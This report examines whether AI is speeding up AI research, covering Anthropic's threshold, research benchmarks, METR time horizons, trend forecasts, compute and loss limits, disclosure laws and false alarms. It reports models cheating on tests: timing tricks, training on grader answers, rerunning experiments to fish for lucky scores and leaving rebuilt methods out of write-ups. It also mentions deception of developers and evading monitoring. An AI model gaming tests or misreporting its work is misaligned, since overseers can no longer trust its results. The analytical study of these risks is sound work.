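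*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must now observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible explanation. The newer wording seems easier to satisfy because AI no longer clearly has to account for the whole doubling.

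### Tests of research ability

In June 2026, Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. No single test covers more than a small part of such a list.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks, such as making a program run faster or training a small model more efficiently. As long as models failed these tasks, the company could argue that they lacked abilities needed to speed up research. It can no longer make that argument from these tasks, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the best human results. Three of the tasks had a threshold equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview passed it on two of them. It also cheated in ways Anthropic had not seen on these tests before. In one task it moved the calculation outside the part of the program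 being timed, and in another it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test set by Epoch AI. Its researchers chose a recent human invention, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. A more generous figure of 35% does not correct for how considerably Sol's technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

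Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Mythos Preview had done something similar in ordinary use at Anthropic. When asked to make a program faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on unchanged code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

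The comparison with the human method is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose an idea that had worked and nobody counted the human ideas that failed. Many good researchers given the same budget might also have found nothing as good. But a lack of inspiration can't fully explain the models' results. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and they still fell short of its results. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, and its write-up did not mention this.

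Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a more open goal in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

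The agents proposed research directions much like the ones the human authors had followed, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. They also asked other AI tools to review their drafts. These tools never recommended acceptance and identified many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

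Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the work. A poor scaffold could also have held the agents back, so the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw almost all the same failures. Blind review would have removed the reviewers' bias, but with blind review a developer can still submit many AI-written papers and report only those that a conference accepts.

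METR found a similar weakness in judgment. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that this length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's latest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR staff who graded them considered none useful.

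Agents do much better when a program can score their work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Kirgis and colleagues list similar successes, including agents that beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. As with computer-checked proofs, the agents could try many times and learn at once whether each attempt had worked. How much AI can speed up research therefore depends on how much of the work can be scored this way and how much the rest slows it down.

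### What staff say about their own speed

Another approach is to ask the researchers. When Anthropic surveyed 18 staff members about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic also asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity, and on average they estimated that they were about four times as productive with it as with no AI.

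A trial METR ran in 2025 gives a good reason to distrust such answers. Experienced software developers believed AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them by 19%, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is little evidence of how fast developers work now, and by February 2026, METR (2026) was reporting new data on how AI accelerates them. But people could easily still misjudge their own speed when using newer tools. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence either way, citing this problem, the small sample and the framing of the questions.

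Even accurate answers would not show how fast AI is improving, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose AI multiplies researchers' output by *u*, and the pace of progress grows as

*u*<sup>*a*</sup>

where *a* is smaller than 1 because labor is only one of the things research needs. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported, or about 40. That makes *a* about 0.19.

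Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, estimates a lower requirement. Companies also make progress by training on more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, *a* is ½ for algorithms, and researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the uplift now needed at about tenfold, with great uncertainty. If a tenfold uplift doubles the overall pace, *a* is about 0.3 for progress as a whole.

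Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally claim a twelvefold uplift from internal models. Using Anthropic's April estimate, that uplift would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, and using Cotra's, about 2.1 times. The same claimed uplift could therefore put progress above or below the threshold, depending on which estimate is used, and nobody has measured the estimated number well.

### Putting many tests on one scale

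The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It works somewhat like the Elo rating in chess, except that models play against tests instead of each other. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*. In the standard form of this method, known as item response theory, the model's expected score is

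1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can therefore be compared through other models and tests.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. The pace had already more than doubled once, and few people attribute that change to AI doing the research, so a doubling alone can't show that a feedback loop has begun.

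Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and used it to check whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. Using only the models that had set a new record, it fitted one line to the scores before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the rate of progress doubled. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

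The ratio varied so much because few models came after any of the breakpoints. A single good model then looks like a larger acceleration the later the analyst puts the breakpoint. Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year, every earlier model was exactly on it, and a new model scores 5 points above it. If the breakpoint is three months before the new model, the score has risen 8.5 points in a quarter of a year, or 34 a year, and the ratio is 2.4. If the breakpoint is nine months before, the score has risen 15.5 points in three-quarters of a year, and the ratio is only 1.5.

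Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's ability. Anthropic did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed. Its interviews indicated that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from AI, though it kept the details secret. Staff looked into claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself and found them overstated. Anthropic also argued that faster progress up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, and that nobody could see what Mythos Preview contributed until Anthropic had built its successors. This is a fair reason not to attribute the faster progress to Mythos Preview, but it also means that a trend line can only show a crossing after it has happened.

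### How long a doubling takes to show

To estimate roughly how long this would take, suppose progress has been running at a well-established 14 points a year and suddenly doubles to 28. A new record-setting model appears every two months, and scores vary around the true trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. That spread seems reasonable, since Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 with a 90% interval from about 145 to 149, and models also differ from the trend for reasons other than measurement error.

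The uncertainty of a fitted slope is

σ / √(Σ(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t̄*)<sup>2</sup>)

where σ is the standard deviation, the *t*<sub>*i*</sub> are the dates of the models and *t̄* is their average date. The sum grows quickly as the dates spread out, so each extra model helps a great deal:

| Months of data | Models | 95% margin on the new rate, points a year | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
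| 2 | 2 | ±33 | 13% |
| 4 | 3 | ±17 | 38% |
| 6 | 4 | ±11 | 74% |
| 8 | 5 | ±7 | 96% |
| 12 | 7 | ±4 | Nearly 100% |

Under these assumptions, analysts need six to eight months to tell a doubling from noise. If the scores are twice as noisy, even a year of data gives only an 87% chance of detecting the doubling. These estimates are also optimistic, because they assume analysts know the old rate exactly and know when the change began. Eight months at the doubled pace would bring as much progress as sixteen months at the old rate.

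### Has Anthropic already crossed it?

METR had a full year of data for its November assessment, and far better access than outsiders usually get. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR thought the overall speedup was around 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

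METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the speedup is 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This falls short of the AI-caused doubling that Anthropic was looking for in April. Under the July wording, the whole 1.9 arguably counts, so the change of definition may matter as much as the measurement.

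Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, but METR was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

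The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could be fully improving itself within a year or so. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's estimate of the speedup was about 1.7 times before it included newer models that outsiders can't use, and that these models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz had expected something like this, but others had not. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

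The opposing case starts from the failures in open-ended research. Owen and Bye judge AI to be "far from automating AI R&D". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress on tasks that a program can score, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that it will lead to an explosion. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

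1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. A hundredfold speedup in half the work doesn't quite double the total. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were already known for a skeptical position, and say that their results are tentative.

These findings are compatible with METR's. An agent that can't choose a good research question may still save a lot of time for someone who can, so AI could double the pace of research without being able to do it alone. The failures are good evidence that the tested models were not the superhuman scientist described in OpenAI's Critical level. They are much weaker evidence against a doubling at Anthropic, which was also using newer internal models by October.

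A better reason to doubt the doubling is that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind in benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If companies are mainly getting faster at improving what benchmarks measure, the index overstates how fast AI is improving at research.

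AI has probably made Anthropic's research substantially faster, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the speedup is somewhat below twofold or above it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redacted evidence may make the case stronger, though METR says much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

Anthropic's public statements were also more definite than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In early November, in a filing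 for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Other companies have not followed. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

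## Ways to detect a threshold before it is crossed

METR needed a year of data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, so the estimate came when the change was well under way. To have time to prepare, a company needs a signal while its models are still below a threshold. It can test for a lower level of ability, extend a trend, or track something easier to measure than ability, such as the computing power used in training. All of these methods have given some warning, but their errors have often been as large as the warning.

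### Early warnings and safety buffers

An early-warning evaluation is a test that triggers a response before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses such tests. For each dangerous capability, the company sets an "alert threshold", a result indicating that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model was still below the critical level, but the company thought later versions might reach it within months.

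The distance between the alert and the threshold is the safety buffer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a large buffer for a hypothetical government project, so that staff would have to report an ability long before it justified halting work. Outsiders usually can't tell how large a company's buffer is, or why the company chose that size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also recommends safety margins. It scored all twelve companies it reviewed below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

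The right size depends mainly on how much a model can improve before the company next learns anything. Suppose ability doubles every *d* months, and the company tests every *T* months and waits *R* months for each result. If a model scores just below the alarm, the company carries on, and its next result arrives *T* + *R* months later. Ability has doubled (*T* + *R*)/*d* times by then. People may also have found better ways to use the model, closing some of the elicitation gap, which adds another *e* doublings. For a threshold *H*, the highest safe level for the alarm is therefore

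*A* = *H* / 2<sup>(*T* + *R*)/*d* + *e*</sup>

One way to measure a model's ability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 64 hours and this length doubles every 4 months. The company tests every 4 months and waits 2 months for results, so each result arrives 6 months, or 1.5 doublings, after the previous test. It expects better elicitation to add one more doubling. Ability could then grow by a factor of 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7, before the company knows, so it should set the alarm at 64/5.7, or about 11 hours.

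That sum leaves no time to build safeguards and assumes that progress is smooth. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year on its internal index, which put the model about five months ahead of schedule. Allowing for such things lowers the alarm a good deal:

| What the buffer allows for, besides one doubling from elicitation | Doublings in total | Alarm level |
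|---|---|---|
| 1 month until the next result | 1.25 | 27 hours |
| 6 months until the next result | 2.5 | 11 hours |
| 6 months, plus 3 to build safeguards | 3.25 | 7 hours |
| 6 months, plus 3 to build safeguards, plus a model 5 months ahead of trend | 4.5 | 3 hours |

If progress then continued at its usual pace, the most cautious of these alarms would go off 18 months before the threshold was reached. Testing more often is another way to be safe without needing such an early alarm.

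The most informative tests, such as uplift trials, are slow. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, classes them as "threat simulation" because they imitate large parts of an attack. The largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory took eight months from start to publication, which is two doublings at the rate in the example. A company would therefore probably have to raise its first alarm with quick written or automated tests and use the slow trial to check it.

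Companies can also schedule tests by growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, instead of by the calendar. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy was to test whenever effective compute had doubled, Anthropic's when it had grown fourfold, and Google DeepMind's when it had grown sixfold. If it grew tenfold a year, these rules would mean a test about every 4, 7 and 9 months respectively. The advantage is that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up, provided the company measures its own algorithmic progress correctly.

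Early-warning tests have tended to trigger early and then stop being useful, as OpenAI's virology questions and Anthropic's research tasks did. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk cannot exceed some level, and that few remaining tests could show this. It suggests measuring models on problems nobody has solved. That would prevent saturation, but failing to solve an open problem is poor evidence that a model is weak, because nearly everybody fails.

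A buffer also protects only against dangers somebody has thought of. Most of the twelve companies in the framework review scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### METR's time horizon

The example measured ability in hours because METR's time horizon does. METR has people with relevant skills complete a large set of tasks and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

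1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log<sub>2</sub>*h* − log<sub>2</sub>*t*)</sup>)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model works, since a model may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most purposes. If *β* is 0.6, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 3 hours or less. A hacker who can try many times may not mind failing half the time, but someone following a long laboratory procedure would.

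According to Newsroom America, the chart that METR updated in November 2026 had shown the horizon doubling about every four months. The worked example uses the same rate, so the alarm for a 64-hour threshold stays at about 11 hours. The alarm level is fairly sensitive to the rate. A doubling time of three months would put it at 8 hours, and the seven months that METR estimated in March 2025, from models going back to 2019, would put it at about 18.

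By this reckoning, the alarm would already have been triggered. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. Two more doublings from 16 hours in April 2026 would give 64 hours in December.

METR could say only "at least" because Mythos Preview was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. To measure a 64-hour horizon properly, METR needs tasks at least that long and people to do them. Having one expert attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. For its November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Such estimates save time but make the horizon measurements less reliable, because nobody has timed a person on the whole task.

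Models also did worse on tasks that need judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people. One number cannot represent an ability that varies this much between kinds of work, so a company should probably set its warning threshold using tasks that resemble the danger it wants to detect.

### Extending a trend

A company that knows the trend can try to forecast when a model will reach the alarm, or the threshold. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did this for three tests of programming, hacking and AI research. It first predicted future models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and then predicted test scores from those ratings. It made separate forecasts for models with ordinary scaffolds and for models whose testers had worked hard to get their best performance. Forecasters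 can use this method for a test that few models have taken, because the ratings go back further than the scores. But an error in predicting the ratings carries over into the predicted scores.

Extrapolating METR's own trend would have underestimated Mythos Preview. In March 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, a horizon of about 50 minutes. Mythos Preview came out a little over 13 months after Sonnet. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 3 hours, and a four-month doubling time between 8 and 9 hours. The measured horizon was at least 16 hours. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in the meantime, but even the faster forecast was too low by almost half, if not more. A company that had sized its buffer by the seven-month trend would have used it up much sooner than planned.

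Trend forecasts fail like this when the rate of progress changes, as it did around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on Epoch's capabilities index and by 40% on METR's time horizon. Someone who extended the earlier trend on the index would have predicted only about half of the later improvement, and could not have learned from the earlier scores that a new method was coming.

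An average across companies can hide when such a break will come. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case its acceleration need not mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. But if this explanation is right, a forecaster could have seen that a company was likely to speed up once it adopted the new method.

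Even specialists who expected very fast progress have recently revised their forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, called such a large acceleration from AI "very unexpected". The acceleration came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of these forecasters had written and that many readers found extreme. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds that an AI better than the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They revised their forecasts within days of a single report, which shows how much those forecasts depend on a few uncertain estimates.

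The novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the error is in the other direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times each company's figure. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

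Both complaints can be right. Naam compares the tidy tasks in a benchmark with messy work inside a company, so his figures don't show that forecasts of benchmark scores were too high. Those forecasts have mostly been too low. The mistake is to treat a forecast of scores as a forecast of what people will accomplish with the model. Hacking resembles a benchmark fairly closely, since a program can check immediately whether a break-in worked. Making a virus is less like a benchmark, and experts expected AI to help novices with it more than it did.

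### Counting the computation

Governments have mostly relied on something simpler, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. A rough formula for it is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can work this out before training begins, without testing anything, and no elicitation gap affects it.

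President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about plans to train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order never required particular tests, so the threshold helped officials identify which models to examine without establishing what those models could do.

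On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the best evidence against such thresholds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outsiders had generally assumed more, a difference he attributes to better algorithms. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter correctly replies that "most" means Anthropic's very strongest models could have used more, but a rule meant to catch dangerous models has to catch more than the single strongest one.

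A fixed threshold also becomes less useful every year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability fivefold each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, and less than 10<sup>25</sup> after about 17 months. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic expects this change to extend coverage to more of its own models than its rivals', which makes the recommendation more credible. But at a fivefold rate of improvement, the lower threshold would offset only those 17 months of progress.

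Kaplan was mainly responding to another proposal. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the *i*th token of a text it has never seen, its loss over *n* tokens is

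*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss has an advantage over computation, because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when models get bigger. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, though they helped competitors.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability OpenAI's newest model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. METR's range for the ratio between the two rates is four to ten, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact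 of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test text was small. If the change is real, the trend in loss has broken too, even though loss is supposed to be the predictable part of AI progress.

It is also hard to tell from a model's loss how dangerous the model is. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company could therefore agree to stop at a certain loss without knowing whether a model at that level could break into a bank.

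Kaplan's main objection is that loss reflects only the first stage of training. It misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can be a great deal:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly identical | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 better | 137 and 149 |

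A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. The scores come from somewhat different test setups, and the two companies measure loss on different text, so only comparisons within a company, such as this one, mean much.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from a Chinese news site, summarizes Kaplan's other two objections, which concern how companies would respond to a limit. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the final model. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

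Kaplan proposes tracking, alongside loss, the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal work would take part. These measures are closer to what people are afraid of, but a company can measure a model's final ability only once it has the model, which can be too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Computation and loss are poor measures of danger, but a company knows them earlier, so they are still useful for deciding when to start testing and how securely to do it.

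### What developers have to disclose

Even if a company detects a danger early, nobody else can prepare unless the company tells them. California, New York and the European Union all have laws about this, and all three use training computation to decide which models count:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties apply | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
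| Training computation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble California's law, covers similarly large developers.

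In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computation threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks. Most developers show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

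A California rule that gets little attention may be the most useful of these for detecting a threshold in advance. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Most of the other duties begin at release or after something has gone wrong. However, the summaries are confidential, and the companies write them themselves. If an ability doubles every four months, most of a doubling could also happen between one summary and the next.

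The incident rules would have helped little in July 2026. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because most types of incident must be severe to be reportable. California's rules also cover a loss of control that injures anyone, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It is arguable whether the break-in met the last condition.

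Companies can go further than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk staff and would also report incidents. The nearest precedent is the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

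### The cost of false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had built and released a copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

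When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it said it was not sure the decision was right and described it partly as an experiment in how to publish such work. Headlines left out the doubt, as they did with ChatGPT agent six years later, and many people now remember OpenAI calling a harmless model too dangerous to release. The delay did little harm, since researchers got a usable model immediately and the full one after nine months, and it gave OpenAI time to study how convincing people found the text. The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary, because when the full model came out in November, people who wanted to deceive others still had cheaper methods.

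GPT-2 is now a standard example in the argument that people should stop listening to safety researchers, because these researchers warned about GPT-2 and then about larger models, and nothing terrible happened. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with a story about a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. A doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 and dies.

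Alexander's point is that "this may be the dose that harms you" was never a prediction that it would. How much credibility a warning should lose depends on how likely it said the harm was. Suppose someone is undecided between a person who says that each new model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster and a person who says that there is no risk. After *n* models without a disaster, the chance that the worried person is right falls from 50% to

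(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (1 + (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

If we start out 50% confident in the view of someone who gave each model a probability *p* of being dangerous, three safe models lower our confidence only to 48.5% when *p* is 2%, but to 0.1% when *p* is 90%. So the critics are right to dismiss someone who was nearly certain that GPT-2 and its successors were dangerous, but wrong to dismiss someone who thought each of them a small risk.

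Alexander limits his defense to dangers that grow and will eventually arrive, as a rising dose of any drug eventually becomes toxic. He contrasts this with a pundit who predicts before every election that one party will abolish democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so repeated failures should count against the pundit. AI seems closer to the drug, since it would be surprising if models never became able to hack important systems. OpenAI now says one of its models can. The fear about GPT-2 was more early than wrong, given that people in a Turing test later picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

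False alarms still have a cost. If acting on an alarm costs *K* and would prevent a harm of size *M*, it is worth acting whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *K*/*M*. When the harm is fifty times the cost, acting is worthwhile at any chance above 2%, even though up to 49 in 50 alarms will be false. This rule works well for a company that only has to switch on a filter. It is harder to follow when the response is to halt development, because *K* is much larger and there is more pressure to find a reason to ignore the alarm.

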